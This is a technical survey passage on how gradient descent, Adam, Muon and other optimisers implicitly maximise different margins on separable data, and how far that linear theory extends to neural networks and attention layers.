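According to *Thumb on the Scale*, Kini and co-authors showed that a loss of this type, the vector-scaling loss, works in overparameterised models, where weights fail. The paper also cites Lai and Muthukumar's finding that an interpolator with adjusted margins can reduce errors when the test data differ from the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* itself studies ordinary weights, which do affect the result when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to separate the data.

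Choosing group-dependent margins or equal group sizes requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, and this is not recorded in many datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) looks for signs of it in the training dynamics and uses them to rebalance the dataset. In its theoretical model, margin growth always slows at first for a majority example. For a minority example, it speeds up if the shortcut contributes more than the core feature, and otherwise slows less than it would for a majority example with the same feature strengths. The signal is imperfect even in this model, because minority examples with strong core features can behave much like majority ones.

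## Adam, Muon and other optimisers maximise other margins

The margin-adjusted losses of the last section change the constraints of the SVM problem, which still minimises the Euclidean length of w. Changing the optimiser can instead change how that length is measured, under the original constraints. Gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, while optimisers that update the weights differently can approach the one with the largest margin under another measure of length.

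### Steepest descent in other norms

A norm, written ‖w‖, measures the length of the weight vector w. Each norm has its own margin, which is the smallest w·x_i in the training set divided by ‖w‖, where x_i is again the input multiplied by its label. Common norms include the Euclidean (L2) norm, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute weights) and the maximum norm (the largest absolute weight).

Each norm also has its own version of gradient descent, called steepest descent. Its step is a multiple of the vector v that minimises

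∇L·v + ½‖v‖².

The steepest descent direction lowers the loss fastest for its length, so it depends on the norm used to measure length. In the L1 norm, every changed weight adds to the length, so the best step changes only the weight with the largest absolute gradient, which gives the coordinate descent used in boosting. In the maximum norm, only the largest change counts, so the best step changes every weight by the same amount, each against the sign of its gradient, which gives sign descent. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent.

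Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent approaches the largest margin in its own norm. The corresponding result for regression, that steepest descent from zero on the squared loss finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, does not hold for general norms. The fit it reaches depends on the step size, and even infinitely small steps can miss the one with the smallest norm.

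The single folded point (2, 1) from the boosting example shows the difference. Starting from zero, each optimiser moves in a straight line:

| Optimiser | Direction | L1 margin | L2 margin | Maximum-norm margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

Each direction has the largest margin in its own column. The classifiers can also give different predictions for new inputs, such as (−1, 1.5), where sign descent gives a positive score and the other two give negative ones.

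Papers name these margins differently. Dividing a point's score by the maximum norm of w gives its L1 distance to the boundary, which is the smallest total change across all features that would bring the point to the boundary. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) therefore uses "L1 margin" for the maximum-norm margin in the table.

### Adam and its stability constant

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradients, and v, of its squared gradients. It then changes the weight by

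−η m/(√v + ε).

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly past values lose weight in the averages, and the stability constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. When the gradient g changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. If |g| is also much larger than ε, the ratio m/(√v + ε) is close to the sign of g, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam with ε set to zero approaches the largest maximum-norm margin on separable data when the learning rate decays like t^(−a), for 0 < a ≤ 1. The shortfall in the margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2) when a is below 2/3, t^(−(1−a)) when a is between 2/3 and 1, and 1/log t when a = 1. The best guaranteed rate, near a = 2/3, is about t^(−1/3), far faster than the 1/log t of plain gradient descent.

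With any fixed positive ε the limit is different, because every gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε as the loss goes to zero. The update is then close to −ηm/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum. Bohan Wang and co-authors proved in 2022 that it approaches the ordinary Euclidean SVM.

The point (2, 1) shows how long the change takes. Without its averaging, Adam changes each weight by ηg/(|g| + ε) per step. With the exponential loss and a learning rate η of 0.001, both weights first grow by about 0.001 per step. After about 6,000 steps they are near (6.1, 6.1), the gradient has fallen to 10⁻⁸, and the steps turn towards (2, 1). But the weights are already large in the direction (1, 1) and now grow only logarithmically, so their ratio takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps to reach 1.5, halfway between the two limits. Averaging lengthens the first stage several-fold and hardly affects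 the second.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves a general version for learning rates that decay like t^(−a). For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)). At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest maximum-norm margin. Getting within a fixed distance of the Euclidean maximum takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. At a = 1, the number of steps before the updates become gradient-like is a power of 1/ε, and the number needed to get near the Euclidean maximum is exponential in such a power.

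In simulations with 64 examples, 128 features and ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83 per cent of the gap in Euclidean margin between the two limits still remained when the updates became gradient-like. The paper also reports on a small ReLU network trained for 100,000 steps to tell handwritten threes from sixes. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, its updates became gradient-like after about 3,000 steps, but none of eight runs got halfway to the Euclidean margin. At ε = 10⁻⁴, three of eight did. For a linear classifier that sees all its data at every step, the theorem without ε therefore describes Adam better at realistic training lengths, even though the theorem with ε gives the true limit.

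### Learning-rate schedules

In a deep network, the learning-rate schedule can change Adam's bias even with ε = 0. The average v can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step, so at the usual β₂ of 0.999, √v takes at least about 2,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. If the learning rate stays high, the gradients eventually shrink slightly faster than √v can, and v consists almost entirely of the remains of early gradients. The relative sizes of v across the weights then stop changing, so Adam becomes gradient descent with a fixed multiplier for each weight.

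Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, prove that in this regime Adam is biased towards a large margin under a weighted Euclidean norm, in which some squared weights count more than others. The weighting depends on the run, including the starting point, so no single norm describes the outcome. Gunasekar and colleagues had found a similar dependence for AdaGrad, an older method that divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

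For a model with L layers and a learning rate proportional to t^α, the boundaries are at α = 1/L − 1 and α = 1/L − 1/2. Below the lower boundary, Adam favours the maximum-norm margin. Between the two, it does so if the gradient converges to a fixed direction with no zero entries. Above the upper boundary, the frozen weighting determines which margin Adam favours. A linear classifier has L = 1, so every decaying schedule gives the maximum-norm margin. With three layers, the boundaries are −0.67 and −0.17, so a constant learning rate (α = 0) falls in the frozen regime.

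Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer networks to separate odd from even digits with several learning-rate schedules. The schedule that decayed most strongly gave the largest maximum-norm margin, and the constant rate gave one of the smallest. Runs with ε = 10⁻⁸ had almost the same margins as runs with ε = 0 for most of training. Their Euclidean margins rose late in training, but the schedules kept the same order by maximum-norm margin to the end, after up to a million steps.

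### Small batches

In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples. With small steps, the limit of ordinary stochastic gradient descent is still the Euclidean SVM. Sign descent is more sensitive to batching, because averaging the signs of the batch gradients doesn't generally give the sign of their average.

Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two points. In one version, the points multiplied by their labels are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), which the direction (1, 1) separates. Sign descent on both points together moves along (1, 1). On one point at a time, every step is a multiple of (1, −1), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (1, −1). Any classifier on that line gets at least one of the points wrong.

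Momentum repairs this by averaging the gradients of recent batches before taking the sign. Li and colleagues prove that steepest descent then reaches a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β₁)m(m² − 1)R,

where γ is the largest margin in the optimiser's norm, m the number of batches per pass through the data and R a bound on the L1 length of an input. Since γ is at most 2R, ten batches per pass require a β₁ of about 0.999 or more before the guarantee says anything. That is pessimistic. In their simulations with ten batches per pass, the Euclidean version came close to the maximum margin at β₁ = 0.99. Correcting each batch's gradient with an occasional full gradient, a technique called variance reduction, recovers the exact limit at any batch size, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

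Without momentum, single-example steps can converge to a solution that does not maximise the margin in any of these norms. When each class has its own feature, normalised steps have the same size for every example, so the limit depends on the number of examples in each class. Repeating an example changes this limit but never changes the SVM solution.

Small batches can also change which margin Adam maximises. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step and no ε converges to the Euclidean SVM. This can happen when every feature is +1 or −1, because the gradient from one example then has the same absolute value for every weight. As a result, v is the same for every weight, and dividing by √v leaves the direction of m unchanged. With all the examples in one batch, the gradients partly cancel by different amounts for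 different weights, so the division changes the direction. On general data, Adam with one example per step maximises the margin under a norm that depends on the data. The paper also proves that sign descent with momentum (Signum) reaches the largest maximum-norm margin at any batch size.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser that several groups have used to train large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix W. In a linear model, the inputs X are then also matrices, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and X. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the Euclidean length of all its entries, and the spectral norm is its largest singular value.

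Steepest descent in the spectral norm replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient with 1, which is called orthogonalisation. For example, if the gradient is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, spectral descent moves along the identity matrix, while gradient descent moves along the gradient itself. Fan and co-authors proved in 2025 that Muon with exact orthogonalisation approaches the largest spectral margin.

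Exact orthogonalisation is expensive, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a stability constant ε of 10⁻⁷, and then passes the singular values five times through the polynomial

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵,

which pushes moderate values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that with a fixed number of such passes and a fixed positive ε, the limit on separable data is the Frobenius margin, the same as for gradient descent. The reason is in the first term of the polynomial. Once the gradient is far smaller than ε, the rescaled singular values are tiny, and each pass simply multiplies them by 3.4445. Five passes multiply them by about 485, so the update is proportional to the gradient again. The result also holds with momentum.

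They then changed one ingredient at a time:

| Version of Muon | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Exact orthogonalisation | Largest spectral margin |
| Fixed number of passes, fixed ε > 0 | Largest Frobenius margin |
| Fixed number of passes, ε = 0 | Can be neither |
| Cubic polynomial, passes growing like log t, fixed ε > 0 | Largest spectral margin |
| Polynomial above, passes growing like log t, ε varied at random with the gradient | Largest spectral margin |

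The cubic polynomial is 1.5s − 0.5s³. Its schedule requires 69 passes at step one million, whereas practitioners use five. Nobody has shown that any number of passes recovers the spectral margin for the polynomial used in practice while ε stays fixed.

As with Adam, the Frobenius limit matters only very late, because the gradient has to be well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, before the update is proportional to the gradient. Until then, the five passes approximate the spectral step but don't equal it. In the diagonal example, they make the smaller singular value larger than the other one.

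### What the choice of margin does to test error

Gradient descent treats all directions alike, so rotating the data rotates its solution, whereas the solution found by sign descent depends on the choice of axes. In the last section's averaging example, with 100 examples and 10,000 features but now with all the labels correct, one step of gradient descent from zero gives the average, whose test error is 1.3 per cent however the signal is oriented. One step of sign descent also fits all the training points, but its test error depends on how the signal is spread across the features. The error is 2.8 per cent if every feature carries an equal share, and 48 per cent if a single feature carries all of it, because that feature gets a weight of the same size as each of the 9,999 useless ones.

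This agrees with the results of Salehi and colleagues on other norms, where the largest-absolute-value norm works well when the true weights are equal in size. Adam can move from maximising one margin to maximising the other during training, so test error may improve or worsen long after training error has reached zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* connects these late changes to grokking and its reverse.

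For spectral descent, the arrangement of the noise also matters. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, compared it with gradient descent on matrix inputs of the form

X_i = y_i S + λ u_i v_iᵀ.

S is a signal that all examples share. The second term is different for every example, so a model can use it to memorise a label but not to classify new examples. They call it a shortcut although, unlike the backgrounds in the bird photographs, it is unrelated to the class. The shortcuts either all have the same v ("collapsed") or each have their own random v ("dispersed"). Their simulation has 100 examples, 45 per cent label noise, a signal of strength 1, shortcuts of strength λ = 125 and vectors u and v in about 100,000 dimensions.

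If exactly 45 labels are wrong, leading-order calculations for these settings give roughly the following test errors on clean labels.

| Shortcuts | Gradient descent, limit | Spectral descent, one step | Spectral descent, limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Dispersed | near 0 | near 0 | 40% |

The simulations had the same ordering. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent was almost perfect and gradient descent was close to guessing. With dispersed shortcuts, gradient descent was much better.

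Gradient descent's weights end up close to the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, so the strong shortcuts dominate them in both arrangements. The damage depends on how much a new shortcut overlaps with the memorised ones. This overlap is random, with a standard deviation of about 490 if they share v and about 1.6 if they don't, against a signal of 10.

Spectral descent limits each singular value separately. Dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 different singular directions, so W can memorise every example at full strength. Adding signal would raise the scores of the 55 correctly labelled examples but lower those of the other 45, which reduces the margin. The W with the largest margin therefore contains almost no signal. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, it contains none, and the classifier is no better than guessing. Collapsed shortcuts share one singular direction,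 so the weights that memorise must divide a fixed length among all 100 examples. Adding signal then increases the margin, because it supplies part of the score for the correctly labelled examples and leaves more of that length for the wrongly labelled ones.

Braun and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs, for a signal of Frobenius norm 1, over a range of shortcut strengths λ where λ² is much larger than n and much smaller than the dimension of u and v. They also prove that one step of spectral descent can fit every noisy label and still predict well. In the dispersed case, further training then makes the classifier worse, so early stopping helps.

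The analysis covers exact orthogonalisation on full batches of synthetic data. Practical Muon converges to the same limit as gradient descent, so in the dispersed case its error should eventually fall again, but only after far more steps than anyone would run.

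## How far the linear theory carries over to neural networks

A linear classifier's score is a sum of features times weights, so the SVM's constraints are linear and only the maximum-margin classifier meets the KKT conditions. A neural network multiplies weights from different layers together, so its constraints are not linear, and a point that meets the KKT conditions may not have the largest margin. Much of the argument for gradient descent still works, provided that multiplying all the network's weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant.

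### Networks that scale with their weights

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and f(θ; x) for its score on an input x. The network is homogeneous of order k if, for every positive c,

f(cθ; x) = c^k f(θ; x).

A linear classifier is homogeneous of order 1. A ReLU network with k layers and no intercepts is homogeneous of order k, because scaling all its weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c once for each layer. Convolutional and max-pooling layers preserve homogeneity. Intercepts after the first layer break it, and so do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

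Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network changes no predicted label, so only the direction of θ matters, as in the linear case. The normalised margin is

min over i of y_i f(θ; x_i) / ‖θ‖^k,

which for k = 1 is the ordinary margin γ.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, follow training from the moment when the total loss drops below a threshold (1 for the exponential loss, log 2 for the logistic loss). Every training example is then on the correct side. They prove that from then on the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without bound, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For the exponential loss with total L, the smoothed margin is

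log(1/L) / ‖θ‖^k.

The smoothed margin is below the exact margin by at most log n/‖θ‖^k, so the gap closes as the weights grow. In the four-point example with unequal weights, the smoothed margin is 1.11 and the exact margin is 1.23 at t = 10³. At t = 10⁶, they are 1.24 and 1.30.

The proof for gradient flow is short. Let q_i = y_i f(θ; x_i) and ρ = ‖θ‖. Homogeneity implies θ·∇q_i = k q_i, so the length of the weights obeys

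ρ dρ/dt = k Σ exp(−q_i) q_i ≥ k L log(1/L).

The inequality holds because no single loss exp(−q_i) exceeds L, which makes every q_i at least log(1/L). The total loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is at least (dρ/dt)². Dividing that rate by L log(1/L) and using the inequality gives

d/dt log log(1/L) ≥ k d/dt log ρ.

So the relative growth rate of log(1/L) is at least that of ρ^k, and their ratio, the smoothed margin, cannot fall. When θ changes direction, ‖dθ/dt‖² is larger than (dρ/dt)², so the smoothed margin strictly increases.

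Because the margin settles at a finite value, log(1/L) ends up proportional to ρ^k. Lyu and Li show that ρ grows like (log t)^(1/k) and the loss shrinks like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/k)). For k = 1 these are the linear rates. For ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, their proof requires a network that is twice differentiable in its weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

A rising margin does not guarantee that the direction of θ converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for networks built from standard layers, including ReLU. They show that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges. Their theorem holds for any network width and any starting weights at which the loss is already below the threshold.

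### Why the limit may not have the largest margin

The limiting direction meets the KKT conditions for the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

For a linear classifier this is the SVM problem. For a network, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a solution to be optimal, just as a function can have zero gradient at a point that is not its minimum.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two positive training points, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), and two hidden units:

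f(x) = v_1 max(w_1·x, 0) + v_2 max(w_2·x, 0).

Suppose the random starting weights give unit 1 a positive input on both points, with v_1 > 0, and unit 2 a negative input on both. Unit 2 then has no effect on the training scores, so its gradient is zero, its weights never change, and unit 1 has to fit both points alone. The sideways parts of the two points cancel, and w_1 turns towards (0, 1). Rescaled so that both scores equal 1, the limit is w_1 = (0, 2) and v_1 = 2, with a squared length of 8. A network that uses one unit per point needs a squared length of only 3.88. Since the order is 2, the normalised margins are 1/8 = 0.125 and 1/3.88 = 0.26, so gradient flow gets less than half of the possible margin. Vardi and colleagues show that the limit is not even a local optimum, because using unit 2 even a little reduces the squared length.

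If the units start in random directions, this arrangement occurs about 0.6 per cent of the time. Moving the points to (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01) makes the outcome much worse, with squared lengths of 200 and 4, but it then occurs in only about one start in 100,000. The example proves that the guarantee fails, but it is weak evidence that gradient descent often ends with a poor margin in larger networks.

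Vardi and colleagues worked out which architectures do come with a guarantee:

| Network, trained by gradient flow | What the limit is guaranteed to be |
| --- | --- |
| Fully connected linear network, any depth | Largest margin |
| Two-layer linear network without shared weights, if no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit | Largest margin |
| Two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example | A local optimum |
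| Two-layer ReLU network without that condition | Not even a local optimum |
| Two-layer convolutional network | Not even a local optimum |

A fully connected linear network computes w·x, where w is a product of matrices. Ji and Telgarsky prove that w converges in direction to the ordinary SVM solution, so depth alone doesn't change the classifier.

A network's pattern of connections can change which margin the shortest parameter vector θ maximizes. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, each feature has its own pair of weights a_j and b_j, and the classifier's weight on that feature is a_j b_j. A product of size c adds at least 2c to the squared length of θ, and it adds exactly 2c when both factors have size √c. The shortest θ that separates the data with a fixed margin therefore gives the classifier with the largest L1 margin, which boosting also tends to increase. Gradient flow can miss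 this classifier. Suppose the data is one positive example at (1, 2), and training starts at a = b = (1, 0). The weights on the second feature have zero gradient and stay at zero, so the classifier's direction remains (1, 0), with an L1 margin of 1. If a and b instead start equal and positive in both features, the weights on the second feature grow faster and the direction tends to (0, 1), which has the largest L1 margin, 2.

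The SVM reappears in every smooth homogeneous network, in a weaker sense. By the KKT conditions, the limiting weights are a combination of the gradients ∇f(θ; x_i). Lyu and Li show that these weights are the hard-margin SVM solution when those gradients are treated as fixed features. But the network learns these features from the training labels. The exact test-error formulas for the linear SVM assume features chosen without using the labels, so they do not apply directly to the network's final features.

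### Wide two-layer networks

When a network has very many hidden units, they start out pointing in nearly every direction, so the trap in the two-unit example disappears. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) uses this to prove that the limit has the largest possible margin.

Unit j contributes v_j max(w_j·x, 0), which depends only on the unit's direction and its size c_j = |v_j|‖w_j‖. As in the diagonal network, the smallest possible squared length of a unit's weights is 2c_j, so when training changes both layers, a short θ means a small sum of sizes. The smallest sum that can build a given function is its variation norm, and Chizat and Bach show that the network converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to this norm. When training changes only the output layer, as in the random-feature model, the relevant quantity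 is Σ v_j², and the network converges to a kernel SVM. Limiting the sum of sizes favours a few large units, while limiting the sum of squares spreads the weight over all of them.

Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. In their data, two coordinates determine the class by placing each input in one of nine clusters with randomly assigned labels, and the remaining coordinates are noise. In two dimensions, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower average test error over 20 runs.

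Their theory offers a reason. The bound on the test error contains a power of R/Δ, where R is the largest length of an input and Δ is the distance between the classes. For the variation norm, that power is about (r + 3)/2, where r is the number of coordinates that matter. For the kernel SVM, r becomes the full number of coordinates. With 2 useful coordinates out of 15, the powers are 2.5 and 9. Neither bound is numerically informative at the experiment's scale. With 256 examples, (R/Δ)^2.5 can be close to a thousand, and the bound divides it by only √256 = 16. The experiment is therefore the better evidence that training both layers helps on data of this kind.

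The theorem assumes that the distribution of the units' directions converges, which nobody had proved. It covers smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, but for the plain ReLU there is only a partial result under a stronger assumption. It gives no convergence rate, so the time needed to get near the limit is unknown.

The starting weights affect which classifier a network approaches during training. When Chizat and Bach started a ReLU network with very large weights, it first behaved like a linear model around its starting point and approached the SVM for that model's kernel, called the tangent kernel. It later moved to the largest variation-norm margin. Ji and Telgarsky trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on data in the plane, and its decision boundary also kept changing long after it had classified every training point correctly. The boundary did not resemble that of the tangent-kernel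 SVM.

### Residual connections, other optimisers and attention

Most networks in use have intercepts or residual connections and so are not homogeneous, but this departure from homogeneity can become negligible as the weights grow. For example, in the residual unit x + v max(wx, 0), where x is a single number, multiplying both weights by 10 multiplies the second term by 100 and leaves the first unchanged. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that, for networks that are nearly homogeneous in this sense, gradient descent on the exponential loss increases the normalised margin almost monotonically and converges in direction, though again only to a KKT point. The result covers networks with residual connections and non-homogeneous activations, but it requires a stronger form of separability than the homogeneous theorems.

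The dependence on the optimiser also carries over. *Flavors of Margin* proves that when steepest descent in any norm trains a homogeneous network, every limit direction satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the margin in that norm. This result covers sign descent and coordinate descent.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, lead to a different SVM. Such a layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, gives each one a score, and outputs a weighted average in which a token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose that training lowers the loss by concentrating the weight on one token in each list. The other weights approach zero only as the score differences go to infinity, so the parameters grow without bound, as they do under the logistic loss. Tarzanagh and co-authors showed in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) that the direction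 then solves a hard-margin problem whose constraints compare tokens within a list:

(score of the selected token) − (score of any other token) ≥ 1.

For example, suppose a token x has score u·x, where u is a trainable vector, and the tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 0), with the weight moving to (1, 0). The shortest u that satisfies the constraints is (0.5, −0.5). With this u, the score of (1, 0) is higher than that of (0, 1) by 1 and higher than that of (−2, 0) by 1.5, so only (0, 1) determines the solution, as a support vector would.

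In a real attention layer, a matrix W produces the scores. Training W directly favours a small Frobenius norm. Transformers instead train two factors, the key and query matrices, whose product is W. Tarzanagh and co-authors proved that training the factors with a vanishing ridge penalty favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, for the same reason that pairs of weights led to the L1 margin. Sheen and co-authors (2024) proved a corresponding result for gradient flow without a penalty, under a separability assumption. These theorems cover single attention layers, not language models with dozens of layers. Even for a single layer, the limit is in general only locally optimal, so which token the layer selects can depend on where training starts.

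### Margins measured after zero training error

Lyu and Li tested their theorem on a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST digits, with and without intercepts. With a constant learning rate, both versions fitted the training data after about 100 epochs, and the normalised margin then rose slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. The measurements for the network without intercepts, trained with the growing learning rate, were:

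| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold, but test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. This drop is 20 of the 10,000 test images and could be chance. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, the margin also rose and test accuracy changed little. Lyu and Li call this gap between margin bounds and actual test error an open question.

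The longer training did have one benefit, which was to make the network more robust to changes in its input. A larger normalised margin guarantees a larger distance from each training point to the decision boundary, as long as the network's output cannot change too fast with its input. Lyu and Li measured how far they had to move an image before the network misclassified it. These distances increased with further training, on both training and test images, but most of the gain came before epoch 935, and the distances did not grow in proportion to the margin.

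Ji and Telgarsky tracked the normalised margin of every CIFAR-10 training image. The margins stabilised in a homogeneous version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the theory predicts. They also stabilised in DenseNet, although its residual-style connections and intercepts are excluded by the theorem. Ji and Telgarsky trained both networks on small batches, which the theorem does not cover either.

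These tests confirm the predicted trends, in networks somewhat beyond those the proofs cover. They don't show how close the final margin is to the largest possible one, which nobody knows how to compute for such networks. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, says that if the margin theory applies to a modern network, the margin in the last hidden layer's features should keep growing after the training error reaches zero, and the classifier should align with an SVM on those features. Diaz-Rodriguez credits Lyu and Li with observing both, but their experiments measured the margin, not the alignment.

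The training conditions are also far from those used in practice. At Lyu and Li's rate, bringing a four-layer network's loss to 10⁻⁸⁸² with a constant learning rate would take roughly 10⁸⁷⁷ steps. The theorem about increasing margins applies once the loss falls below the threshold, but the theorems about the limit describe a state that ordinary training never approaches.

There is also doubt about whether gradient descent's preference explains good test performance at all. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weight vectors at random until one had a low training loss, and the resulting network predicted competitively with trained networks. Wilson argues that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise badly, and that adding parameters widens the difference. Random drawing works only for small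 problems, since the chance of fitting every label by luck falls quickly as n grows. The experiments still show that a network's architecture can favour good solutions regardless of the optimiser.

### How often double descent matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that researchers can produce but practitioners rarely encounter. Suitable regularisation, including early stopping, should remove the peak, and they suggest this is why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it. They still consider double descent worth using to test general theories, but compare explaining the curve for its own sake to solving a puzzle. They credit it with prompting work on benign overfitting, the bias-variance tradeoff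 and learning rates that differ between layers.

A tuned ridge penalty or well-timed early stopping removes most peaks, though the peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100. When engineers skip regularisation, the peak can still be a practical problem, as Klishin and colleagues found with sensors.

For language models, the missing peak has a simpler explanation than regularisation. Wilson notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterised. A widely used rule from Hoffmann and co-authors' 2022 study of language-model scaling is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and each token is a separate prediction to fit. Such a model is far from fitting its training text exactly, so it is much too small to reach a peak, and adding parameters lowers the loss. Scaling studies in that range could not have found a peak, and their smooth curves are not evidence about what happens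 beyond the interpolation threshold. Transformers trained on only a few thousand sentences did show a peak.

Several kinds of model in use do fit their training data exactly:

- Image classifiers often do. Lyu and Li note that leading convolutional networks can fit even randomly labelled images, and the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on photographs of birds and celebrities fitted all their labels.
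- Fully grown decision trees do so by construction.
- Linear classifiers with at least as many features as examples can always do so when the inputs are in general position. This is common in genetics, where a study may have hundreds of samples and hundreds of thousands of variants. It also happens when someone trains a linear classifier on a large network's internal features with few labelled examples. With 4,096 features and 1,000 examples, for instance, κ is about 4.

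The linear theory applies most directly to the last group, but popular software such as scikit-learn adds a ridge penalty to logistic regression by default. The fitted classifier may therefore classify every training example correctly without being the hard-margin SVM.

Wilson and Diaz-Rodriguez both see more value in such cases than calling them edge cases would imply, though neither is replying to Jeffares and van der Schaar. Wilson treats double descent as one consequence of the general principle that a flexible model that favors simple solutions can predict well at any size. Diaz-Rodriguez defends small experiments in simple models, provided that they predict something measurable in larger ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar ask for much the same, so they disagree mainly about how much of the existing work meets that standard. The margin theory meets it reasonably well, since it predicted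 the margin growth that Lyu and Li then measured, but it has not predicted test error in a deep network.
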